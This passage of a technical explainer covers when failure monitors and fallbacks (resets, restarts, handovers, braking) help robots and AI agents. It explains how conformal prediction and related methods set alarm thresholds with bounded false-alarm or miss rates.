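They recommend estimating the three numbers in a trial of about 50 tasks. In such a trial on ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent failed 89% of the time. The intervention rescued about 12% of the failing runs and spoiled about 56% of the successful ones, so the formula predicts a gain when the failure rate is above 82%. It correctly predicted a gain here. On all 202 tasks, the best-supported gain in success rate was 2.8 points, from 5.8% to 8.6%. However, the 56% figure comes from few runs, since only about one task in ten succeeded in the trial.

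Vasudev and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, and the critic's interventions lowered the agent's accuracy at every one. The agent answered 57% of the questions correctly without help and between 43% and 54% with the interventions. At the standard threshold of 0.6 it scored 51%, close to the 49% it scored when the interventions came just as often but at random steps.

Much of the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have answered correctly at once. In this experiment, even a perfect critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success rates by just 4 to 8 points, because the fallback did not rescue most of those runs.

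#### Two states with the same risk

A failure score can also be accurate without including all the information the decision needs. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares two states with the same high risk of failure. In one, a stronger model could still complete the task, so the system should hand over to it. In the other, the task can no longer be completed, so the system should give up. A threshold on the risk treats both states the same way.

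Like the RESCUE experiments, these experiments replayed runs to a chosen point and tried each option from there: continuing, handing over to an expert or quitting. On ALFWorld, among states with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. States where handing over was best and states where quitting was best were mixed all along the scale.

Calibration adjusts a score so that a value of 0.7 means a failure rate of 70%. It cannot separate false alarms from real failures, because it usually keeps the order of the states. The same states then end up on the same side of a suitably adjusted threshold. Zhang and colleagues reduced the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the loss from wrong decisions did not change.

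They then trained the same model on the same inputs to predict the value of handing over instead of the chance of failure, and the average loss compared with the best option fell from 0.513 to 0.094. The expert in these tests knew the solutions, which makes handing over look better than it usually is.

A more realistic test used 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger agent. A controller that triggered on predicted failure handed over to GPT-5.4 in 48% of episodes and succeeded in 37%. A controller that learned from the outcomes of interventions handed over in 35% and succeeded in 45%. Handing over every time succeeded in 40%.

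The gains were much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was for the same model to check its own answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the online gain may come from the controller choosing better when to quit, which their test could not separate from better handovers. Collecting the training data roughly doubled the cost of running the agent, although in a separate test a quarter of the extra runs preserved 92% of the gain. The method also requires an environment that developers can replay under identical conditions, which they cannot do with a delivery robot's fall down a flight of stairs.

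#### Restarting a coding agent

A restart gives a coding agent a fresh attempt but throws away its work. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, studied when restarting helps, using 147,002 recorded runs of agents trying to fix software problems. They trained several predictors on the early part of each run, up to the first 20,000 tokens (the chunks of text a language model processes).

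The predictors separated hard problems from easy ones to some extent, but they did no better than chance at separating successful from failed attempts at the same problem. A restart after a low score therefore usually meant another attempt at a hard problem with less of the budget left.

Srinivasan and colleagues replayed the records with a limit of 75,000 tokens per problem. In one of the four settings, restarting low-scoring runs solved 20.7% of the problems, while letting every run continue solved 28.7%. Continuing solved more problems at a lower cost than restarting in 216 of the 224 combinations of setting, limit and threshold.

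The reset model in RESCUE can overestimate the value of a reset because it assumes that a new attempt is a fresh draw from the whole workload. If a wet floor caused the robot's trouble, the robot faces the same wet floor after a reset, and its second attempt is far more likely to fail than an average attempt.

### Cheaper fallbacks and lower thresholds

A better fallback can make the same alarms more useful. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced the reset with the recovery manoeuvre, the monitors' extra cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but it still did not fall convincingly below the cost of never intervening.

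Restarts of coding agents show the effect more clearly. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) let a restarted agent use the edits from its interrupted run, but not the reasoning behind them. They compared this with restarting from scratch at two alarm thresholds. At the stricter threshold, the monitor was allowed to stop about 10% of the runs that would have succeeded, and at the looser one about 25%. Without restarts, the agent solved 66.6% of the problems.

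| Fallback | Success at the 10% level | Success at the 25% level |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from nothing | 67.2% | 66.8% |
| Restart with the earlier edits available | 69.8% | 71.8% |

At the looser threshold, the monitor stopped about 388 of every 1,000 runs, of which 228 would have failed and 160 would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch rescued about 46 of the failing runs but lost 44 of the successful ones, so the alarms had almost no net benefit. With the edits available, restarting rescued 66 and lost only 14. Each needless alarm then did about a third as much harm, and the looser threshold became the better one.

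The improvement required 43.8% more tokens in total at the looser level and 30.3% more at the stricter one. Restarts also had a fresh budget, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues made both attempts share one. Both studies found that restarting from scratch gains little.

Robot arms can also benefit from small corrections. *CheckVLA* (2026) describes a system for mobile robots that rewrites the next few actions when a check fails, without stopping the task. Under deliberate disturbances, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 47.6%. The harm rate was 2.8%, and episodes took 18% longer. Because this kind of correction disrupts the task less than a reset, it can still be worthwhile at false-alarm rates that would make resets do more harm than good.

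A system with several fallbacks needs a threshold for each. For card fraud, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues suggest phoning the customer when fraud is possible and blocking the card when it is nearly certain. Phoning takes more work, but a needless call annoys the customer less than a needless block.

The delivery robot can combine slowing down with halting in the same way. In the earlier example of a poster in the corridor, slowing down delayed the robot by 3 seconds and halting delayed it by 120, so if a needless halt counts as a loss of 1, a needless slowdown counts as 0.025. Suppose slowing down avoids a loss of 49 when needed, and halting avoids 99. Slowing down is then better than continuing at full speed when the chance of failure exceeds 0.025/49.025, or about 1 in 2,000.

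Halting has to be better than slowing down as well as carrying on. Compared with slowing down, it loses 0.975 more when it is needless and 50 less when it is needed, so it is the better choice only when the probability that it is needed exceeds 0.975/50.975, or about 1.9%. The option to slow down therefore nearly doubles the threshold for halting, which was 1% when halting was the only fallback.

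## Calibrating the false-alarm rate with conformal prediction

Once a developer knows what rate of needless fallbacks is acceptable, they need a threshold that keeps the monitor within it. Fitting a curve to past scores and taking the threshold from its upper tail is risky because few scores fall there. Conformal prediction instead sets the threshold by counting how many past episodes scored above it. This bounds the false alarm rate for any distribution of scores, as long as future episodes are exchangeable with the recorded ones.

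### A threshold from 99 deliveries

Suppose the delivery robot has completed 99 deliveries under its nominal policy while the monitor recorded scores without acting on them. The developer will accept false alarms in 5% of successful deliveries. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, sets the threshold as follows:

1. Take the highest novelty score of each delivery, its peak.
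2. Sort the peaks from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of deliveries, α is the accepted false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.95 = 95.
4. Use the k-th lowest peak as the threshold.

The method is called "split" because the developer must keep these episodes separate from the ones that trained the policy and the novelty score.

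The proof considers the next successful delivery together with the 99 recorded ones. The 100 deliveries are exchangeable if putting them in a different order would not change their joint probability. The new peak is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it is higher than at least 95 of the recorded peaks, which puts it at rank 96 or above. Five of the 100 ranks qualify, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. In general, the chance is at most

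(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

A delivery's peak exceeds the threshold exactly when at least one of its steps does, so the bound applies to the whole delivery, however many steps it has. The argument depends only on the order of the peaks, so their distribution can have any shape.

The method needs at least 1/α − 1 successful episodes, which is 19 for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate. With fewer, k is larger than n and no recorded peak is high enough, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. For the two robot-arm policies in the previous section, the tolerable false-alarm rates were 1.01% and 0.45%, which require at least 99 and 222 successful episodes. Römer and colleagues had 10 successful runs for each of their two real-robot tasks and tried target rates from 1% to 10%. By this formula, ten runs give a finite threshold only at 10%.

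### Why single steps are the wrong unit

Calibrating on steps gives the developer many more scores, but it limits only the share of steps with an alarm, and the developer still knows almost nothing about the share of deliveries with one. If each of the 99 deliveries has 200 steps, the developer has 19,800 scores and can set the threshold so that only 5% of them, or 990, exceed it. If those 990 are spread evenly, there are ten in every delivery, and the monitor would have interrupted all 99. If they come in long runs, they could all fall in five deliveries.

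The rank argument also fails for pooled steps, because neighbouring steps resemble each other and shuffling them would change their joint probability.

A developer could keep the false-alarm rate per delivery at 5% by allowing a rate of 0.025% at each of the 200 steps. Setting a threshold for such a small rate takes at least 3,999 recorded deliveries, and the threshold would also be higher than necessary when false alarms cluster. Setting the threshold from the peaks avoids both problems.

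### Thresholds that change during an episode

A constant threshold has to allow for the most unusual moments of ordinary episodes. Suppose the robot's forecasts are off by about 0.5 centimetres in corridors and 1.5 centimetres when it bumps over the sill of a lift. A threshold high enough for the sill will miss a slide of 1.5 centimetres in a corridor. Functional conformal prediction solves this by setting a separate threshold for each moment of the episode, while still bounding the false-alarm rate for the whole episode.

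Römer and colleagues used it because their scores varied a lot during a run and were often lowest at the start. They calculate the threshold from successful runs:

1. Divide the runs into two groups.
2. Average the scores of one group at each time t. Call this average μ(t).
3. For each run i in the other group, find its largest deviation from the average, R_i = max over t of |η_i(t) − μ(t)| / s(t). Here η_i(t) is the run's score at time t, and s(t) is a scale that can be larger at moments when ordinary scores vary more.
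4. Sort these deviations and choose a value c from them, just as the simple method chooses a threshold from the sorted peaks.
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds μ(t) + c × s(t).

Each run in the second group contributes a single number, so the rank argument works as before. If c is 3 and the scale is 0.1 centimetres in corridors and 0.4 at the sill, the delivery robot's thresholds are 0.8 and 2.7 centimetres. The robot can then cross the sill without raising an alarm, while a slide of 1.5 centimetres in a corridor raises one.

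The band is slightly more conservative than necessary because a run with unusually low scores also deviates from the average and can raise c, even though low scores never cause an alarm.

Römer and colleagues calibrate their two signals separately and require both for an alarm. The combination cannot raise more false alarms than either signal alone, so the bound still holds. If either signal alone could trigger an alarm, the two false-alarm rates could add up, and the developer would have to calibrate each signal at half the accepted rate.

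The score need not measure novelty. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of band to the scores of a small network that takes as input the internal activations of a vision-language-action model. Using runs labelled only as successes or failures, they trained the network to give failed runs a higher maximum score than successful ones, and to score the steps after the sharpest rise in a failed run above those before it. The bound holds however the network is trained, provided the developer calibrates the threshold on separate successful runs.

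#### Target and realised rates

Römer and colleagues compared a band, a constant threshold, and a simpler threshold set separately for each step, which has no guarantee for the whole run. They averaged the results over ten target rates from 1% to 10%, so the average target was 5.5%.

| Threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught | Average time of a correct alarm (share of the maximum run length) |
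|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 16% | 72% | 47% |
| Constant | 13% | 59% | 45% |
| Separate for each step | 35% | 91% | 30% |

The separate thresholds, each calibrated for its own step alone, gave a false alarm rate more than six times the average target. They also caught the most failures and caught them earliest, so Römer and colleagues chose them for their main results. The 91% of failures caught and 65% of successes undisturbed reported in the opening section therefore came from a version without the conformal guarantee.

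The band and the constant threshold also produced false alarms at two to three times the target rate. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only new successful runs under the same conditions as the calibration runs. Most of the test runs, and all of those on the real robots, had altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size or a rope in a new position.

A second reason may be that Römer and colleagues used the same successful runs to train their novelty detector and to set the thresholds. They acknowledge that the theorem requires separate runs, but report that using the same runs for both worked well. A detector may give lower scores to runs it was trained on than to new ones, which would make the thresholds too low.

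When either signal alone could raise an alarm, 82% of successful runs had a false alarm with the bands and 57% with the constant thresholds. Under the calibration conditions, the sum of the two bounds would have capped the average false-alarm rate at 11%.

### A bound on false alarms does not limit missed detections

Suppose a faulty monitor ignores the robot and draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each delivery. The developer calibrates it on many successful deliveries and gets a threshold of about 0.95. The monitor then raises a false alarm in 5% of successful deliveries, which satisfies the theorem, but it also misses 95% of the deliveries that are going to fail.

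The calibration data contain no failures, so they give no information about how failures score. The table above gives the shares of failures caught in test runs, and these could be very different for another kind of failure. A developer who wants a bound on missed detections has to calibrate on failures.

### Calibrating on failures

Sinha and colleagues did this for Fallback-Safe MPC. Its safety theorem requires an alarm no later than the first perception fault, which is the first step at which the error in the estimated state exceeds the tolerance. To calibrate the monitor, they record episodes together with the true state, find the first fault in each, and keep the novelty score at that step. They leave out episodes without a fault.

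During operation, the monitor compares the current score a with the N recorded fault scores and raises an alarm if

(number of recorded fault scores above a + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted miss rate. A random number decides how to count ties. With 99 recorded faults and δ = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when at least 5 of the recorded scores are below the current one, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest fault score. The score at a new fault is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The monitor misses the fault only if that score has one of the five lowest ranks, which has a 5% chance.

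The monitor checks the score at every step, but the proof by Sinha and colleagues uses only the score at the first fault, because an alarm at or before that step satisfies the safety theorem. They therefore do not have to account for the dependence between steps.

#### The bound and its conditions

The general form of the bound is

P(no alarm up to the first fault, given a fault) ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV(P, P′).

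The term 1/(N + 1) covers rounding. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. P is the distribution of the true state, the estimate and the score at the first fault in the recorded episodes, and P′ is the corresponding distribution in deployment. With 99 faults and δ = 0.05, the bound is 6% if the distributions match and 26% if they differ by 0.2. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound this distance tightly without further assumptions, so a developer can expect the guarantee to weaken in new conditions but cannot tell by how much.

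The distance is zero if the developer records the episodes in the same mix of environments as in deployment, using the same planner and a monitor with access to the true state. The planner must match because a different one would take the machine to different places before the fault. Recording is also safe because the monitor can see the true state and triggers the fallback as soon as a fault occurs.

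To keep the total miss rate within δ, Sinha and colleagues run the rule at δ − 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of recorded faults. This level is positive only if N is greater than 1/δ − 1, so a 5% miss rate requires at least 20 faults. With fewer, the monitor raises an alarm at every step. Calibrating the false-alarm rate on too few successes instead produces a monitor that never raises an alarm.

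Collecting 20 failures from a good policy takes a long time. If the delivery robot fails once in 1,000 deliveries, that would take about 20,000 deliveries. The developer could instead provoke faults in a simulator or supervised trials. Sinha and colleagues have in mind developers who know that a new setting will cause trouble, such as a company that trained an aircraft on American runways and now wants to use it in Europe.

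#### Taxiing in bad weather

They tested the method in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator, on an aircraft taxiing along a runway at constant speed. A neural network trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. In 20 runs where rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates deteriorated immediately and the aircraft left the runway every time.

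In the main test, each run started in clear weather, and visibility could start to worsen at a random moment. Heading errors above 7 degrees and distance errors above 1.3 metres counted as faults, and the aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The novelty score came from an autoencoder, as in Richter and Roy's robot.

Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The miss rate stayed below the bound at every setting. The monitor triggered almost no fallbacks in runs without a perception fault, for accepted miss rates as low as 5%. At an accepted miss rate of 10%, the aircraft never broke its safety limits. In over 80% of the runs with a fallback, it would have broken them without the fallback.

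In up to a fifth of the runs with a fallback, the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway. These were false alarms by the per-episode definition, even if the network's estimates had become poor. The bound does not limit false alarms, so the low rate of fallbacks without a fault came from how well this score separated clear images from rainy ones. The test runs had the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so the experiment confirms the bound under its own assumptions but does not test it in new conditions.

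#### When one threshold can meet both targets

A developer with enough successes and failures can calibrate on both. Suppose that keeping false alarms at or below 5% requires a threshold of at least 2.4 centimetres, based on the successes, and keeping misses at or below 5% requires a threshold of at most 3.1 centimetres, based on the failures. Any threshold between these values meets both targets. If the second limit were 1.6 centimetres instead, no threshold would meet both targets, and the developer would have to relax one or find a better score.

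### The luck of the calibration sample

The 5% in the rank argument is an average over all sets of 99 deliveries that the developer might have recorded. The true rate for the set the developer actually has may be higher or lower. It is above 5% if at most 4 of the 99 recorded peaks fall in the top 5% of all possible peaks, because the 95th-lowest peak is then too low.

With 99 calibration deliveries and a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% in about 44% of calibrations and above 8% in about 10%. Large overshoots are more common with smaller samples. With 19 deliveries and the same target, the true rate is above 10% in about 14% of calibrations, compared with 2.5% for 99 deliveries.

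#### Certifying both error rates

A developer who wants confidence in one particular threshold can use Learn-then-Test. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to robot monitors. It controls the false alarm rate together with the rate of early detection, meaning alarms raised at or before the time when the failure begins.

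The method assumes that every candidate threshold breaks at least one of the two targets, and accepts a threshold only if the records make this very unlikely:

1. Count the recorded successes in which the candidate threshold would have raised an alarm.
2. Count the recorded failures in which it would have raised no alarm by the time the failure began.
3. For each count, calculate the chance of a result that low if the true rate were exactly at the limit of its target.
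4. Accept the threshold only if both chances are small enough.

Podolinsky and colleagues test 181 thresholds. Testing so many makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so they divide an overall error allowance of 10% among 40 sequences of tests, giving each 0.25%.

Suppose there are 80 successes and 100 failures, which is typical of their calibration sets, and the developer wants at most 20% false alarms and at least 50% early detections. The method then accepts a threshold only if it would have caused at most 6 false alarms in the 80 successes and caught at least 65 of the 100 failures early. Split conformal prediction with the same 20% target would allow 15 false alarms. The method's limit is stricter because its guarantee holds with 90% confidence for the calibration set the developer has. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

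#### Results on familiar and new tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues tested this in simulation with a small network that reads a robot policy's internal activations. They did 14 runs, which differed in the held-out tasks or the random seed, and used seven false-alarm targets from 10% to 50%. Depending on the target, the method found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 runs.

| Check | Learn-then-Test, in runs with an accepted threshold | Split conformal prediction on peaks |
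|---|---|---|
| False alarm target met, familiar tasks | 100% of runs | 57–71% of runs |
| False alarm target met, new tasks | 40–86% | At most 21% |
| Early detection target met, new tasks | 57–90% | No target |

Podolinsky and colleagues argue that methods that always return a threshold can give a false sense of safety. But on familiar tasks, the 57–71% is roughly what the theory predicts, because a threshold that bounds the average false-alarm rate should meet its target in somewhat more than half of calibrations, as in the example with 99 deliveries.

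The difference on new tasks is more important but less clear. Learn-then-Test is scored only on the runs where it accepted a threshold, and the runs it left out were probably the hardest. There are also so few runs that a single one changes the percentages by 7 points or more, and Podolinsky and colleagues describe these percentages as trends. Neither method has a guarantee on new tasks.

The method also needs a lot of data. The real-robot experiments had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration, too few to certify both targets together in at least half of the runs.

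Gemini, a language model, labelled the moment when each failure became apparent in the videos. An alarm at that moment still counts as early, so a developer whose robot needs time to stop should subtract the stopping time from the labelled moment before calibrating.

#### How many alarms are real

With limits on both errors, a developer can also calculate the smallest share of alarms that are real. If a share π of episodes would fail, at least a share β of failures are detected and at most a share α of successes have false alarms, this is

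πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

In the simulated tasks, 58% of the recorded episodes were failures. With β = 50% and α = 20%, at least 78% of alarms would be real. For a policy that fails in 1% of episodes, the guaranteed share of real alarms under the same certificate is only 2.5%. The certificate therefore cannot replace the cost calculation in the previous section, which takes into account how often the policy fails.

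### Novelty breaks exchangeability

All these calibrations assume that deployment resembles the records, but a novelty monitor is meant to detect when it does not. After painters turn the corridor green, the robot might raise a false alarm in every delivery. The 5% bound would not apply, because deliveries in the green corridor are not exchangeable with the recorded ones in the white corridor. In the robot-arm experiments of the previous section, a monitor with a 5% target had an average false-alarm rate of 26.5% on new tasks.

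The bound can also fail when conditions change in ordinary ways. If the developer recorded all 99 deliveries in one dry week, they share the same weather, lighting and cleaning schedule, and a delivery in a wet November comes from a different population. Recording on many days helps, but, as with retraining the novelty detector, the developer should include wet days only once the nominal policy can drive safely on wet floors.

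Even when exchangeability holds, false alarms can be concentrated in one kind of episode. Suppose one delivery in ten uses the lift. A monitor that raises a false alarm in half of the lift deliveries and in none of the others meets a 5% target, but staff on the upper floors would find it unreliable. The developer can calibrate a separate threshold for lift deliveries, which requires at least 19 successful lift deliveries for a 5% rate.

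### The fallback changes the records

The developer records the calibration deliveries with the fallback switched off, and then switches it on. The bound still applies to the first alarm in a delivery, because the nominal policy controls the robot until then, just as it did during calibration. After the first alarm, the robot may have slowed down or moved somewhere unusual, and its scores are no longer comparable with the recorded ones, so the bound does not cover a second alarm after control returns to the nominal policy.

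Recalibrating on records from normal operation is riskier. When an alarm interrupts a delivery, nobody sees how the nominal policy would have fared, so the developer may keep only the deliveries without an alarm. Their peak scores are all below the current threshold, so the new threshold will be lower.

Suppose the original threshold interrupted 5% of successful deliveries. The 95th percentile of the remaining ones is about the 90th percentile of all successful deliveries, so the new threshold interrupts 9.75%. After ten calibrations, including the first, the rate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, although the developer aimed for 5% every time.

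Records of failures have a similar bias. Early alarms prevent some faults, so the faults that still occur tend to have lower scores. A developer who calibrates only on these recorded faults will get a lower threshold and more false alarms.

To avoid both problems, the developer can occasionally let the nominal policy continue after an alarm, for instance in a fenced test corridor or with a person at the stop button. The developer can also replay the interrupted episodes in a simulator, if the simulator models the novelty correctly.

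### Adjusting the limit during operation

If conditions keep changing, past records soon stop being representative. A quantile tracker avoids this problem by adjusting its threshold after every step, and its guarantee does not require exchangeability. Huang and colleagues used one to set the margin of error for their simulated car.

For the delivery robot, let s_t be the error in its position forecast at step t, which lies between 0 and a maximum B, and let q_t be the current limit. Let err_t be 1 if s_t > q_t, and 0 otherwise. After each step, the tracker sets

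q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α),

where α is the target share of steps on which the error exceeds the limit, and η controls how fast the limit moves. With a target of 10%, the limit rises by 0.9η after an error above it and falls by 0.1η after any other step. It therefore stays level on average when one error in ten is above it.

#### The long-run guarantee

Adding up the updates over W steps, starting at step T, gives

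q_{T+W} − q_T = η × (number of errors above the limit − αW).

Dividing by ηW and rearranging,

share of errors above the limit = α + (q_{T+W} − q_T) / (ηW).

The limit cannot move far enough to make the last term large. If it is above B, no error can exceed it, so it falls. If it is below 0, every error exceeds it, so it rises. One update can take it past the top of this range by at most η(1 − α) and past the bottom by at most ηα. If the limit starts within this slightly wider range, it stays there, so it can never change by more than B + η. Therefore

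share of errors above the limit ≤ α + (B + η) / (ηW).

This proof doesn't use probability, so the result holds on a dry floor, on a wet floor, and for a sequence of errors that somebody chose to defeat the tracker.

Huang and colleagues set η to about a tenth of the largest error. With η = 0.1B, the last term is 11/W, so for a target of 10%, the share is at most 11.1% over 1,000 steps and 21% over 100 steps.

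#### What can go wrong at a given moment

Over 12 steps, the same formula gives more than 100%, so it does not rule out 12 errors in a row above the limit. The robot travels 1.8 metres in that time, more than twice the 0.75 metres within which it had to start braking before the stairs.

A useless tracker can also satisfy a long-run guarantee. Suppose it repeatedly sets the limit so high for nine steps that no error can exceed it, then so low on the tenth that every error does. Errors exceed the limit on exactly 10% of steps, but the limit contains no information about the robot's situation.

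Using the moving limit as the alarm threshold creates a more practical problem, because the tracker adapts to the new conditions and the alarm mostly stops while they persist. Suppose the largest possible error is 10 centimetres, so η is 1 centimetre, and the limit is at 1 centimetre when the robot reaches a wet floor where its forecasts are off by 4 centimetres. The limit rises to 1.9, 2.8, 3.7 and then 4.6 centimetres. The alarm stops after four steps, or 0.4 seconds, and from then on sounds only about once every ten steps, even though the floor is still wet.

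The switching rule of Huang and colleagues avoids this by using the moving limit as the novelty score and keeping the threshold fixed. If the delivery robot's fallback starts when the limit reaches 3 centimetres, the alarm starts after three steps on the wet floor and continues as long as the robot's forecasts stay this poor. Once the forecasts are accurate again, the limit falls by 0.1 centimetres per step, and the alarm ends within two seconds.
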